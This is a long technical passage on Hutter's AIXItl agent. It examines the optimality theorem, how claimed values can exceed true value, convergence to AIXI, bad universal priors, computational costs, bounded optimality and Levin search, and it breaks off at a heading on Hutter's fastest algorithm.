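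Proving VA(p) is harder than Hutter suggests when p is a program that searches for proofs. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose a candidate accepts proofs in the same system that AIXItl uses in step 1, and keeps searching through more of them over its lifetime. If the system were inconsistent, it would contain a proof for a claim of one million, and the candidate would eventually find that proof and print the claim. A proof of VA(p) would therefore also prove that the system is consistent, which the system cannot do. The candidate can avoid this problem by using a weaker system that AIXItl's own system can prove reliable, such as ordinary arithmetic if AIXItl uses set theory. A program that calculates its claims from running totals doesn't have this problem, because it never relies on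 a proof it has found.

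## What does the optimality theorem prove?

Hutter proved one theorem about AIXItl, that its algorithm p* ranks at least as high as every policy that fits the three bounds. But the ranking compares programs' estimates of their own future reward, so any conclusion about the rewards AIXItl collects needs further argument. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence* introduced both the ranking and the theorem in 2000.

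### The effective intelligence order

Hutter calls a program p "effectively more or equally intelligent" than a program p′, written p ⪰ᶜ p′, if

w(h) ≥ w′(h) for every cycle k and every history h of the cycles before k

where w(h) is the claim that p outputs after h, and w′(h) is the claim of p′. The actions of the two programs don't appear in the definition. Hutter had earlier ranked policies by their true value V, and he suggests reading the new order as an approximation to that one.

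Because the condition covers every history, many pairs of programs have no ranking. In the box from the previous section, Always-A claims 24/32 in cycle 1 and Always-B claims 12/32. After a press of A that earns 0, Always-A claims 0 and Always-B claims 8/32, so neither ranks above the other. Hutter calls the order co-enumerable because a single history can refute a ranking, but no finite number of histories can confirm one.

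Two programs can also rank equally but behave differently. For example, a program that always presses A ties with one that always presses B if both always output a value estimate of 0.

The order means little unless the claims are restricted. Boast, which claims 100 in every cycle, ranks above every other program in the box, including p*. Hutter says that when the order is restricted to valid approximations, it reflects the quality of the programs' outputs and their ability to justify them.

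### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a program p meets these conditions:

- p is at most l bits long.
- In every cycle, p needs at most t steps to output its claim and its action.
- A proof of VA(p) exists that is at most l_P bits long.

Then p* ⪰ᶜ p. The same p* ranks at least as high as every such program, because its construction uses l, t and l_P but no information about p. The theorem also bounds the computation time of p*, which the next section examines, and its length, which grows only with the logarithm of l · t · l_P because p* consists of a fixed procedure and these three numbers.

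Hutter says the theorem is easy to see, and the proof is indeed short. Step 1 of the algorithm goes through all strings of l_P bits, so it finds the proof of VA(p) and keeps p. Step 2 does not discard p, because p is short enough. The timer in step 3 never stops p, because p always finishes within t steps. So in every cycle, and after every history, p's claim is one of those that p* compares. The maximum of a set of numbers is at least as large as each number in the set. (The nine steps output only an action, so to rank p* at all one has to count the winning claim as part of its output.)

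The argument uses the proof of VA(p) only to get p onto the list. It would still work if AIXItl instead admitted programs that provably never take the same action three times in a row. The theorem would then show that p* claims at least as much as every such program. Any connection between high claims and good behaviour must therefore come from VA.

VA holds for every candidate, since each one has a proof of it. The theorem would be about reward only if VA also held for p* itself, so that p*'s claimed value never exceeded its actual value. The theorem doesn't establish this, and it can be false.

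### A claim of 10 and a value of 1

Take another box with buttons A and B, and let cycle 3 be the last. One environment program has weight 1/2. It pays 20 in cycle 3 if the agent has pressed A in all three cycles, and it pays 2 in cycle 2 if the agent presses A and then B. It pays nothing else, and all other environment programs pay nothing at all. AIXItl has two candidates:

- **Patient** presses A in every cycle. It claims 10 in cycle 1 and 0 from then on.
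- **Hasty** presses B in every cycle. It claims 1 in cycle 2 if the agent pressed A in cycle 1 and received 0. Otherwise it claims 0.

Both are valid approximations. Patient's value in cycle 1 is half of 20, which is exactly what it claims. A claim of 0 is always safe. Hasty's value in cycle 2, after A is pressed, is half of 2.

| Cycle | Patient: claim | V | Hasty: claim | V | p* presses | Reward |
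|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | A | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | B | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | either | 0 |

AIXItl follows Patient in cycle 1, so its claimed value is 10. In cycle 2 it switches to Hasty, which has the higher claimed value, and loses the large reward. The true value of p* in cycle 1 was 1. If the first environment program is the real one, AIXItl earns 2 instead of the 20 that Patient alone would have earned.

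The theorem holds throughout. On this history, p*'s claimed values are 10, 1 and 0, and Patient's are 10, 0 and 0. So p* is effectively at least as intelligent as a program that would have earned ten times as much, and raising the prize in cycle 3 would increase that ratio without limit.

Changing programs can also help. In the box from the previous section, p* claimed a value of 24/32 in cycle 1, when it followed Always-A. Always-A on its own was worth 30/32, but the actual value of p* was at least 32/32 because it changes to Always-B if the first press of A earns nothing.

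AIXItl would have avoided the loss if a third candidate had pressed A and claimed 10 in cycle 2 as well. Such a program is easy to write for a box this small, but in general it may not exist within the bounds, because a program can be able to compute its average value without being able to compute its value after each percept.

Suppose the box answers the first press of A with a random string of 500 bits. The environment then applies an invertible scrambling function to the string a trillion times, and gives a prize of 40 for pressing A throughout only if the result starts with a 1. Each possible result comes from exactly one string, so exactly half of the strings win, and Patient can prove in advance that its value is 10. Once the string appears, Patient's value is either positive or 0. If t is far below a trillion steps and the scrambling has no shortcut, Patient can't compute which in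 time. VA(p) covers every history, including those with a losing string, so Patient has to claim 0. Hasty's small reward is still guaranteed, and Hasty takes over whichever string appears.

The timer can cause a similar problem. The previous section described a program whose valid claim depends on factoring a large number in the next cycle, but the timer stops it before it finishes. The theorem's time condition excludes this program as a competitor, but step 3 does not remove it from the candidates. Its claim can therefore win a cycle and displace a fast program that would have fulfilled its own claim.

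Both effects follow from Hutter's definitions, and they show that some of his summaries are too strong. He writes that the theorem roughly means that if a computable solution to some or all AI problems exists, p* is such a solution. But in the first example, Patient is a computable solution that meets all the conditions, and p* does not match it. The abstract of the 2003 paper calls AIXItl "effectively more intelligent" than any other agent bounded by t and l, which is accurate if "effectively" is read in its technical sense and the condition about proofs is added. The web page for *Universal Artificial Intelligence* omits "effectively" and calls AIXItl "superior" to any other bounded agent, which the theorem does not establish.

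### Hutter's caveat about foreign policies

One limitation Hutter lists, the difficulty of taking over another player's chess game (described in the previous section), comes close to the problem. He adds that a policy may steer the environment in a direction it is specialised for, which makes it harder for a "foreign" policy to displace it.

The caveat concerns the newcomer, which has to wait because its value is low. The program in charge can also lose control, because AIXItl compares claims, and a program's claim can fall even when its value doesn't. Suppose a chess program sacrifices its queen for a forced win ten moves later and claims the value of a win. In the next cycle, it spends all its time choosing a move and outputs a claim of 0. A cautious program that can guarantee a small chance of a draw now has the highest claim, so it takes over a position without a queen.

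Independent episodes limit the loss to the current game, but the same thing can happen again in the next one.

### Closing the gap with consistent claims

A stronger condition on the claims removes the difference between what p* announces and what it is worth. Let y be the action that a program chooses after history h, and let x be a percept that may follow, with reward r(x). Write ξ(hyx) for the total weight of the environment programs that reproduce h and then answer y with x. The program's claims are consistent if, after every history,

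w(h) ≤ Σ_x [ ξ(hyx) · r(x) + w(hyx) ]

So the program may claim no more than the weighted reward of the current cycle plus the sum of its claims in the next cycle. Those claims need no extra weights because V is not normalised. The true value V satisfies the formula with equality. Patient violates it in cycle 1, where the left side is 10 and the right side is 0.

If AIXItl admits only programs with a short proof that their claims are consistent, and all claims count rewards up to the same last cycle m, then p* never claims more than its own value. The proof works backwards from cycle m. No later claims exist in that cycle, so the winning claim is at most the weighted reward for the winning program's action. AIXItl takes that action, so the value of p* is at least the claim.

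In cycle m−1, the winning claim is at most the weighted reward for the action plus the same program's claims in cycle m. Those claims are at most the highest claims in cycle m, which are at most the value of p* there. So the value of p* in cycle m−1 is also at least the winning claim, and the same step works for every earlier cycle.

With this condition, the theorem shows that after every history, the value of p* is at least as high as the value any admitted program claims. It therefore does at least as well as every program whose claims are exact. A program such as Switch, which has a high value but claims a low one, could still be better. The proof must also be about each program combined with its timer, because a claim of 0 after a timeout can make the previous claim inconsistent.

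The requirement can lower the agent's value. In the scrambled-string example, no program within the time limit can consistently claim 10, so the repaired algorithm can't announce 10. It can still end up with a value of 1, for example by following a program that presses A and then B, whereas an agent that kept to Patient until the end would have been worth 10. Timeouts aside, never changing programs also makes the announcement true, because the agent is then worth exactly as much as the program it chose. But that agent can't switch to a better program after a poor result, so in the earlier box it would be worth 30/32, less than AIXItl.

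The fixed last cycle is essential. Hutter's formulas allow the last cycle to depend on the current one, so the agent could, for example, always look two cycles ahead. Suppose a box has buttons A and B and gives a reward only for the first press of A, which is worth 1 − 1/k in cycle k. Program E presses A in even cycles and B in odd ones, and program O does the reverse. In an odd cycle k, O would get 1 − 1/k immediately, while E would get 1 − 1/(k+1) in the next cycle. E's claim is higher, so AIXItl follows E and presses B. In the next cycle O's claim is higher, and AIXItl presses B again. Every claim is true and consistent, but AIXItl never presses A and gets no reward. AIXI with the same two-cycle horizon would never press A either, so AIXItl inherits this fault from AIXI.

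### Does AIXItl approach AIXI?

Hutter expects AIXItl's behaviour to converge to AIXI's "in some sense" as t, l and l_P grow, because provable claims can come arbitrarily close to V*, the highest value of any policy. He doesn't prove convergence, but it follows from the definitions when the last cycle m is fixed.

The programs p_i from the previous section approximate V* for i steps and store the plan behind their claim. With a fixed m there are only finitely many histories, so for any ε > 0 there is a single i for which the claim of p_i is within ε of V* after every history. Once the bounds are large enough to admit this p_i, the highest claim is always within ε of V*.

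AIXItl may follow some other program p, but only if p's claimed value is at least as high. Since p is a valid approximation, continuing as p would after its action is worth at least V* − ε. The action is therefore nearly optimal, even if AIXItl switches to another program in the next cycle. The argument also covers slow programs, provided that a program's claimed value is 0 from the moment the timer first stops it.

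After each history, there is some gap in value between the best action and the best non-optimal action. With finitely many histories, one of these gaps is the smallest. When ε is smaller than this gap, AIXItl takes an optimal action in every cycle, so it behaves as AIXI does, up to the choice between tied actions. The losses from changing programs also disappear, because p_i now claims nearly the full value of a good plan in every cycle.

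No program can compute sufficient bounds from the lifetime m. If one could, it could then run p* and so compute AIXI for every lifetime, which Leike and Hutter proved impossible. They state the result for a program that receives m as input because the question is trivial for a single m, where the optimal policy is a finite table and some program contains that table. In this sense, the web page for *Universal Artificial Intelligence* is right to say that AIXI's actions are limit-computable for any fixed finite lifetime.

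A function is limit computable if some program produces a series of guesses that converges to the right answer, even if we can never tell how close the guesses are. Running AIXItl with larger and larger time and length bounds, and recording its action each time, produces such a series whenever its actions converge. So AIXItl can only converge to an agent that is limit computable.

Leike and Hutter classify several versions of AIXI in this way. They also consider ε-optimal agents, whose value after every history is within ε of the best possible. An agent with an infinite horizon uses discounting, which gives later rewards less weight so that their sum stays finite.

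| Version of AIXI | Exactly optimal agent | ε-optimal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime | at most one level harder than limit computable | limit computable |
| Infinite horizon, original value | not limit computable for some universal machines | not limit computable for some universal machines |
| Infinite horizon, revised value | at most one level harder than limit computable | limit computable |

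"One level harder" means that the guesses converge if the computer can also look up whether any given program halts. Exact optimality is harder because the guesses may alternate forever between two equally good actions. An ε-optimal agent can take either. Leike and Hutter point out that settling for ε-optimality loses little, because ε may shrink towards 0 over time at any computable rate.

The two infinite-horizon versions differ in how they treat environments that stop producing percepts. Suppose the agent must choose between two buttons. The first gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The second gives a reward of 0.01, after which the environment continues forever without further rewards. The original definition counts only rewards in histories that never end, so the first button has a value of 0 and the agent presses the second. The revised definition counts every reward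 the agent receives, so the agent presses the first.

This difference determines whether AIXItl can converge. With the original value and an unfavourable universal machine, AIXItl can't converge even to an ε-optimal agent, no matter how its bounds grow. With the revised value, extending the horizon can only add rewards, so V* can again be approximated from below, and there are lower bounds to prove for the candidates. The argument for a fixed m then applies to each history separately, because rewards after some cycle are discounted too heavily to matter.

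However, no fixed bounds are enough for all histories. For a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine that gives weight 1/2 to the following environment and 1/8 to an ordinary universal mixture. The environment first shows the agent a number that encodes a program, and the agent then chooses between two buttons. One gives a reward of 1/2 in every later cycle. The other gives a reward of 1 in every later cycle if the program halts, but ends the environment if it doesn't. With rewards scaled so that values lie between 0 and 1, pressing the wrong button loses at least 1/8 in value. An agent that always stays within 1/9 of the optimum would therefore solve the halting problem. AIXItl with fixed bounds is a computer program, so it must press the wrong button for some numbers.

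### When the universal machine is badly chosen

Convergence to AIXI is only as valuable as AIXI itself. The length of an environment program depends on the programming language, which in this theory is a universal Turing machine. For prediction, the choice of machine matters little in the long run, because changing it changes the number of errors by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI has no such guarantee.

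Their simplest example makes AIXI indifferent between all actions for a lifetime of m cycles. The new machine reads the first m bits of every program as a mask. If bit k of the mask is 1, it swaps buttons A and B in cycle k before passing the press to the rest of the program. With m = 1, a 2-bit program that gives a reward of 1 for A becomes two 3-bit programs, one that rewards A and one that rewards B. Each has weight 1/8, so both buttons have the same value. The same holds for any program and any m, because every mask has equal weight. Every policy is then optimal, including one that presses buttons at random.

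Hutter's theorem about AIXItl still holds for this machine because the proof does not use ξ, so AIXItl has the highest provable claims. But every policy now has the same value, so the programs' claims differ only in how accurately they estimate that value, and AIXItl presses whichever button the program with the best estimate presses.

Leike and Hutter concede that this machine is unnatural. Its shortest program is longer than m bits, and the effect disappears if the machine stays the same and the lifetime grows. Prediction has a similar weakness over short periods, because a predictor may be wrong in all of the first m cycles if its shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits.

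The other example, the dogmatic prior, doesn't depend on a finite lifetime. It can be built around any computable policy π, such as always pressing A. One environment behaves like the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates from it. The prior assigns 99% of the weight to this environment and the remaining 1% to the ordinary mixture. The result is still a universal mixture, since every environment program keeps a positive weight.

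As long as the agent follows π, the two parts predict the same percepts, so no experience shifts the weight between them. AIXI expects at most 1% of the highest possible reward if it departs from π. It therefore follows π as long as it expects more than that from doing so, even if pressing B would yield a hundred times as much in the real environment. A mistaken predictor sees its errors and corrects them, but AIXI never presses B, so it never finds out that the punishment doesn't exist.

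AIXItl inherits this behaviour through VA. A valid approximation that departs from π cannot report a value above that 1%, so AIXItl ranks any candidate that follows π and reports a provably valid higher value above all of them. Larger bounds make the problem worse because they admit better estimates of the same V, which makes AIXItl more certain to select a candidate that follows π.

Whether AIXI counts as optimal also depends on the choice of universal machine. Legg–Hutter intelligence scores an agent by its rewards in all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI has the highest score if the score and the agent use the same machine. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if the machines differ, and that any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the score uses a suitable machine.

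A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This definition uses no weights, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets it in the class of all computable environments. Suppose policy B does better than policy A in one environment. The two must act differently at some point, and another environment gives reward 1 forever after A's action at that point and 0 forever after B's, so A does better there.

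Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, dependent on the choice of universal machine, though they think it may still serve as a gold standard for AI. A criterion for natural machines would rule out the bad choices, but nobody has found a satisfactory one. They also mention adding an exploration component, so that the agent sometimes tries actions that look worse under its prior. An AIXItl with this component would sometimes have to choose a different action from that of the program with the highest claimed value, which would not count in its favor under Hutter's theorem.

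## How much computation does it need, and what use is a result with such costs?

Hutter's theorem gives three costs for the algorithm p*:

- setup time: O(l_P² · 2^(l_P)) steps, once
- time per cycle: O(2^l · t) steps
- length of p*: O(log(l · t · l_P)) bits

The O means "up to a constant factor", and this constant does not depend on the three bounds.

### Where the costs come from

The setup checks every string of l_P bits to see whether it is a proof. There are 2^(l_P) such strings, and checking one takes on the order of l_P² steps, so the setup takes on the order of l_P² · 2^(l_P) steps. It uses no information about the environment, so anyone who had run it once could copy the resulting list of programs to every later agent with the same definitions and bounds.

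In each cycle, AIXItl runs every program on its list for up to t steps and looks for the highest claim. There are 2^l strings of exactly l bits and about as many shorter ones, so the list has at most about 2 · 2^l entries if each program is listed only once. Hutter's nine steps do not specify this. The same program turns up under many different proofs, so a list with repeats could be far longer than 2^l.

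The length of p* hardly grows with the bounds, because writing down a number n takes only about log n bits.

The theorem gives no bound on memory. Every candidate keeps its own working memory from one cycle to the next and can fill up to t new cells per cycle, so after k cycles the total can reach about 2^l · t · k cells.

### A small case in numbers

Suppose l is 100 bits, l_P is 1,000 bits and t is 10^9 steps, on a computer that does 10^18 steps a second.

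| Cost | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | 10^6 · 2^1000 ≈ 10^307 | 3 × 10^281 years |
| One cycle | 10^9 · 2^100 ≈ 1.3 × 10^39 | 4 × 10^13 years |

A single action takes about 3,000 times the age of the universe, and the setup takes as long as 8 × 10^267 actions. Hutter admits that the setup makes the bound on the time per cycle less meaningful in practice, since no agent will run for enough cycles for their total time to match the setup time. Specifying l, l_P and t adds only about 47 bits to the length of p* (7 for l, 10 for l_P and 30 for t). Doubling l would add one more bit and multiply the time per cycle by 10^30.

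These bounds are also much too small to be useful. A 100-bit program is about 12 characters of text. A program of 1,000 characters has 8,000 bits, and 2^8000 is about 10^2408. The proof has only 125 characters, which must include the program, a reference to the definition of V and an argument that the claims are valid. Unless the formal system has very convenient abbreviations, the list will probably be empty.

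Faster computers don't help much, because doubling the speed adds only one bit to l. At one action per second, the computer in the example could run 10^9 programs per cycle, which allows an l of about 30 bits. A year of setup would allow an l_P of about 72 bits, or nine characters. According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), the computation spent on the largest AI training runs has grown about fourfold per year over the last decade. If that growth continued, l would gain two bits a year, reaching 100 bits after 35 years and 8,000 bits after about 4,000 years.

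The candidates don't interact while they run, so 2^l computers working in parallel could finish a cycle in little more than t steps. For l = 100, that would take 10^30 computers. The setup could be split up in the same way, but it has 10^301 strings to check, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

### Why the setup dominates

The setup takes so much more computation than the cycles because l_P is much larger than l. Each proof has to contain the whole program as well as the argument about its claims.

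The setup takes as long as

l_P² · 2^(l_P − l) / t

cycles, so what matters is mainly how many bits the proof needs beyond the program. Even if proofs needed only 100 bits more than a 100-bit program, the setup would take as long as 5 × 10^25 cycles.

### An agent outside the class it beats

Since p* is short, it may well have fewer than l bits. But it isn't one of the agents that the theorem compares it with, because it needs about 2^l · t steps per cycle and they may use only t. In the example, p* has 10^39 steps per cycle and the other agents have 10^9.

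A larger AIXItl with a high enough time limit could in principle run a smaller one, p*, as a candidate. But it would need a proof of VA(p*), the statement that p* never claims more than its value. The example of Patient and Hasty showed that p* can claim 10 when its value is 1. In such a case VA(p*) is false, so a sound formal system cannot prove it.

The difference in computation time makes the theorem much less impressive as a statement about hardware. A brute-force chess player that examines one continuation per step can search three moves ahead in 10^9 steps and 13 moves ahead in 10^39. So the computer that lets AIXItl match the claims of the best 100-bit programs would also let this crude player search ten moves further. AIXItl competes with a much better class of programs than the time-limited mixture does, but those programs have the same disadvantage in computation time.

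### What the setup could do for RSA

Hutter also applies his RSA example to AIXItl. No practical setup time is enough to find the prime factors of a large key. In theory, though, a long enough setup lets AIXItl find them "once-and-for-all", after which decryption is easy.

Hutter doesn't say how this would work, and it isn't obvious, because the setup ends before the agent has seen the key. But the setup can admit programs that each contain a fixed number. In every cycle, such a program tests whether its number divides the key. If it does, the program decrypts the message and claims part of the reward. Otherwise it claims 0. The test is fast, and the proofs of VA(p) for these programs differ only in that number.

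If the prime factors have 1,000 bits each, l must be more than 1,000 bits for the list to include the right program. AIXItl then runs more than 10^301 programs in every cycle, nearly all of which contain a useless number. This is trial division, the simplest way to factor a number, with the trials spread over the candidate programs. AIXItl as a whole repeats the search each time it acts, even though no single candidate has to search for the factors.

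The example shows why the total computation can be unreasonable even when t is reasonable. A program is often fast because it contains the results of earlier work, which make it longer. Sunehag measures the work of acquiring a capability separately from the work of using it. For example, a table of solved chess endgames takes a lot of computation to build but little to consult. Sunehag notes that the AIXI ideal doesn't account for the computation an agent saves by doing such work once and reusing it. AIXItl's candidate programs can reuse work because they keep their memory. But the setup, by far the largest piece of up-front work, produces only a list of admissible programs, and AIXItl still has to run all of them for every action.

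### "(Mere) computational questions"

Hutter says that a direct implementation of AIXItl is possible for toy environments at best, and that removing the factor 2^l without giving up universality will almost certainly be very difficult. His fastest algorithm removes this factor in theory, but introduces an even larger additive constant. One could search for programs and proofs more cleverly than by enumerating them, but he concedes that this seems to have "transferred the AI problem just to a different level".

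Hutter considers the transfer an achievement because it reduces AI to "(mere) computational questions". With unlimited computation, perfect chess is trivial, since the rules already determine what perfect play is. Driving a car or surviving in nature would still not be trivial, because nobody has stated the problem precisely. AIXI is meant to do that for all such tasks at once. He argues that even the most general rival systems either make further assumptions about the environment or have no clear claim to universal optimality.

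Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher working on his own general AI system, expressed a similar view in 2002 on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Hutter's website reproduces part of the exchange, without names, as *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*. Goertzel called the work "more exciting theoretically than pragmatically" and did not think AIXItl was a good way to build anything, because its constants include the computation needed to try every other program before finding the best one. He still considered the work highly significant. He argued that if intelligence means maximising some function of a system's behaviour, then only the problems of time and memory are left.

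Roger Penrose has suggested that brains depend on physical processes that no ordinary computer can carry out. Goertzel also pointed out that a theorem with unlimited constants cannot exclude a weaker possibility, that an ordinary computer could be intelligent in principle, but only a machine using unusual physics could do it with the time and space available in our universe. He strongly doubted that this is the case.

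The reduction is less complete than Hutter and Goertzel suggest, because some of the remaining choices aren't about computation. Someone has to choose the universal machine, and Leike and Hutter showed that a bad choice can make AIXI follow an arbitrary policy. Leike notes in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that AIXI needs only the universal machine, whereas AIXItl's proof search also needs a formal system with axioms that are neither too weak nor too strong.

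The thesis also states that AIXItl does not converge to AIXI in the limit, which would mean that even unlimited computation is not enough to reach AIXI. But *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* says that convergence can be shown when values are lower semicomputable, depending on the strength of the proof system. This fits the previous section, where AIXItl converged for a fixed last cycle but could fail to converge with the original infinite-horizon value.

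It is also unclear how much a precise definition helps. Chess had one long before computers existed, and brute-force search was an obvious solution, but people still didn't know how to write a strong program that finishes in time. Hutter's reduction puts the rest of AI in the position that chess was in. This is progress for tasks that nobody could define, but most of the work of building an agent remains.

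### How large does l have to be?

Another contributor to the mailing list thinks the computational demands are less serious than Hutter's mathematics implies. In *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, this person estimates, without giving a calculation, that the exponent can be much smaller than most people believe. It can be small enough for human-level AI on silicon, although the computation needed starts to climb steeply at some point.

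The estimate is hard to believe for AIXItl itself. With t = 10^9 and one action per second, the computer in the example can only search programs of up to 30 bits, so a human-level agent would have to fit into about four characters. The contributor may have had a cleverer search in mind, or a programming language in which useful programs are very short.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proposes measuring a program's length relative to all the information already available. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but a computer with internet access can get it with one short command, and a reader who has memorised the play needs only the words "Text of Hamlet". The proposal concerns prediction, and its ideal predictor is still incomputable. But applying the same idea to AIXItl would shorten many good policies considerably, since a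 policy could call existing software instead of containing it.

This approach would probably reduce l_P less. A proof that a policy never overestimates its own value has to establish what the software called by the policy will do. Either the proof contains that reasoning, or somebody has to add suitable theorems about the software to the axioms beforehand. So the approach reduces the 2^l factor in the computation for each cycle, but the setup, which already took more computation, may take almost as much as before.

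Hutter suggests that l might have to be large because evolution has done an enormous amount of computation and may have stored results in our genes that no short program could recover in a reasonable time. His extreme example is the number Ω, whose first n binary digits contain the answers to about 2^n undecidable problems. If human reasoning depends on something like this, intelligence is complicated, and nobody can derive an efficient algorithm for it from a simple definition. One could copy the information from genes or brains into an AI system, but Hutter says that the important part of the theory would then be missing. He offers no evidence that genes contain anything like Ω. The milder claim that good policies need a lot of stored knowledge seems more plausible.

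### Judging a program by what its machine could do

Five years before AIXItl, Russell and Subramanian argued in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that AI needed a different kind of theory. They call an agent calculatively rational if it eventually returns the action that would have been right when it began to think. A chess program can have this property even if it takes 10^50 times too long. They consider the property of limited practical value and doubt that designs with it are good starting points for building efficient agents. The factor 2^l in AIXItl's computation time passes 10^50 when the program length limit l reaches 167 bits, or about 21 characters.

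Their alternative, bounded optimality, compares programs that run on the same machine. A program is bounded optimal if no other program for that machine does better in the given environments, including the effects of computation time. Every machine has at least one program that meets this standard.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate bounded optimality with an automated mail sorter. Letters arrive at irregular intervals, and the machine can choose among neural networks, of which the slower ones are more accurate. The optimal program runs several networks in sequence, so it has a rough answer ready if time runs out early. At about six letters a minute, it performs about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

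Exact bounded optimality is too strict for most general results, so they also define a version that allows a constant factor, as complexity theory does when it compares algorithms. Write U(p, M, n) for the lowest utility that program p achieves on machine M in any environment of complexity n. Then p is asymptotically bounded optimal if constants k and n₀ exist such that

U(p, kM, n) ≥ U(p′, M, n) for every program p′ and every n > n₀

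where kM is the machine M made k times as fast. In words, p may need a faster machine to match its rivals, but the same speed-up must be enough for all rivals and all sufficiently complex environments.

They show that k can be small even when the program doesn't know how much time it has. Suppose three rules have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds to run. If the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere in the first 10 seconds, the best program runs the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule. It has an answer of quality 0.2 after 2 seconds and one of quality 0.5 after 7 seconds.

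The universal program instead runs the best program for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds in turn. It therefore does nothing at first, then runs the 2-second rule twice, and then runs the 7-second rule. On a machine four times as fast, it reaches quality 0.2 after half a second and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds, so it is ahead at every possible deadline. A factor of 4 is enough because the time spent on earlier attempts at most doubles the total, and the gap between one deadline and the next at most doubles it again.

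AIXItl's guarantee has a similar form. If a machine can hold only programs of up to l bits, p* on a machine about 2^l times as fast makes claims at least as high as those of any such program with a short enough proof. For l = 100, the constant k is about 10^30 instead of 4. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with an asymptotically bounded-optimal program "unless k were enormous", so AIXItl clearly falls under their exception. It also doesn't meet their definition, which compares utility, because Hutter's theorem compares only claims.

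AIXItl's setup is also a problem. In Hutter's model, the environment waits for each action, so only the number of steps matters. In the mail sorter, the next letter arrives whether or not the program has finished. To complete its setup within the time of one ordinary action, AIXItl would need a machine about 10^298 times as fast. Slowing the environment by the same factor would also work in theory, but Russell and Subramanian reject this as a less realistic version of speeding up the machine.

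Their approach has the opposite weakness. They can prove so much about the mail sorter because they assume a fixed set of rules, a simple machine and a known distribution of deadlines. They also show how a program could learn the rules and their accuracy from examples, but they admit that their agents are very simple and that exact bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve for larger classes of programs. Hutter assumes almost nothing about the environment, and his agent needs much more computation as a result. Bounded optimality is the more useful standard for building an agent, while Hutter's theorem is more useful for showing that a general problem has a computable solution of some kind.

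### What practical AI has used

*From AGI to ASI*, which Hutter co-wrote with Genewein and others, says that algorithms which approximate AIXI from below are still impractical. Brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for linear improvements in intelligence, which makes them more interesting in theory than in practice. The paper compares the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately tell anyone how to build a modern combustion engine.

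The comparison with thermodynamics suits AIXI better than AIXItl. Thermodynamics gives engineers a calculable limit on efficiency to compare with a real engine. AIXItl is a construction, and the computation it uses is little evidence of how much a good agent needs. A neural network with 100 billion parameters of 16 bits each is, in effect, a program of more than 10^12 bits. Training finds such programs by adjusting the parameters step by step, without going through 2^l alternatives. Training is not guaranteed to find the best program, so the search through 2^l alternatives is needed for Hutter's guarantee but not for finding good programs in general.

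Genewein and colleagues connect the theory to current AI. They say that training a large model to predict text can count as a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression, to which the AIXI recipe would add explicit planning. They regard this as some support for the view that current methods can go far, though they also say that universal AI theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI. Trained predictors approximate AIXI's universal mixture, but this connection doesn't involve what AIXItl adds, which is the enumeration of policies and the proofs about the policies' claims.

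## How is it related to Levin search and Hutter's fastest algorithm?

AIXItl searches all short programs for one to follow, without needing to know beforehand which are good. Leonid Levin published an algorithm of this kind for ordinary computing problems in 1973, now known as Levin search. In 2002 Hutter published another, called M, which he presented as the fastest algorithm for all well-defined problems. According to Hutter, M arose from the construction of AIXItl. The three algorithms distinguish good programs from bad ones in different ways, which explains most of the differences in how much computation they need.

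### Levin search

Levin search is for inversion problems, where the task is to find a y with g(y) = x, given a value x and a function g that is quick to compute. Factoring is an example, with multiplication as g.

The search runs every program p on x in parallel and gives it a share 2^(−ℓ(p)) of the computing time. When a program prints an answer y, the search computes g(y) and stops if the result is x. If p solves the problem, the search needs at most

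2^(ℓ(p)) · time⁺_p(x)

steps, where time⁺_p(x) is the running time of p plus the time to check its answer. For a 20-bit program that takes 1,000 steps including the check, this is about a billion steps. A 100-bit program costs about 10^30 times its own running time.

An ordinary computer can get nearly the same result by working in phases. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) shows this using an analysis by Solomonoff. In each phase t = 2, 4, 8 and so on, the computer takes every program p whose length ℓ(p) is at most log₂ t bits and runs it from the start for t · 2^(−ℓ(p)) steps. The 20-bit program gets its 1,000 steps in phase t = 2^30, and the phases up to and including that one take about two billion steps in total.

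An even simpler version runs program 1 in every second step, program 2 in every second remaining step, and so on. This slows program k down by a factor of about 2^k, and k can itself be about 2^l for a program of l bits. Even so, the simple version is only a constant factor slower than the search in phases because, as Hutter points out, that search is itself one of the programs on the list. This argument doesn't apply to AIXItl, which is too slow to be one of its own candidates.

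Without the check, a program that immediately prints an arbitrary number would end the search. So Levin search works only where checking is quick, and Hutter names three problems it doesn't suit. One is matrix multiplication, where he knew no way to check a product faster than computing it. A well-known randomised test is faster, but it has a small chance of accepting a wrong product. Another is deciding whether a logical formula can be true, because a "no" comes with nothing to check. The third is reinforcement learning, where checking an action would mean computing the incomputable value V.

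Hutter says that Levin search has nevertheless solved rather difficult machine learning problems. Chedid also recalls that in 1985 Solomonoff proposed reducing the factor 2^(ℓ(p)) by storing the solutions to earlier problems and letting new programs refer to them. If three references of 10 bits each can replace 300 bits of program, the factor falls from 2^300 to 2^30.

### How M works

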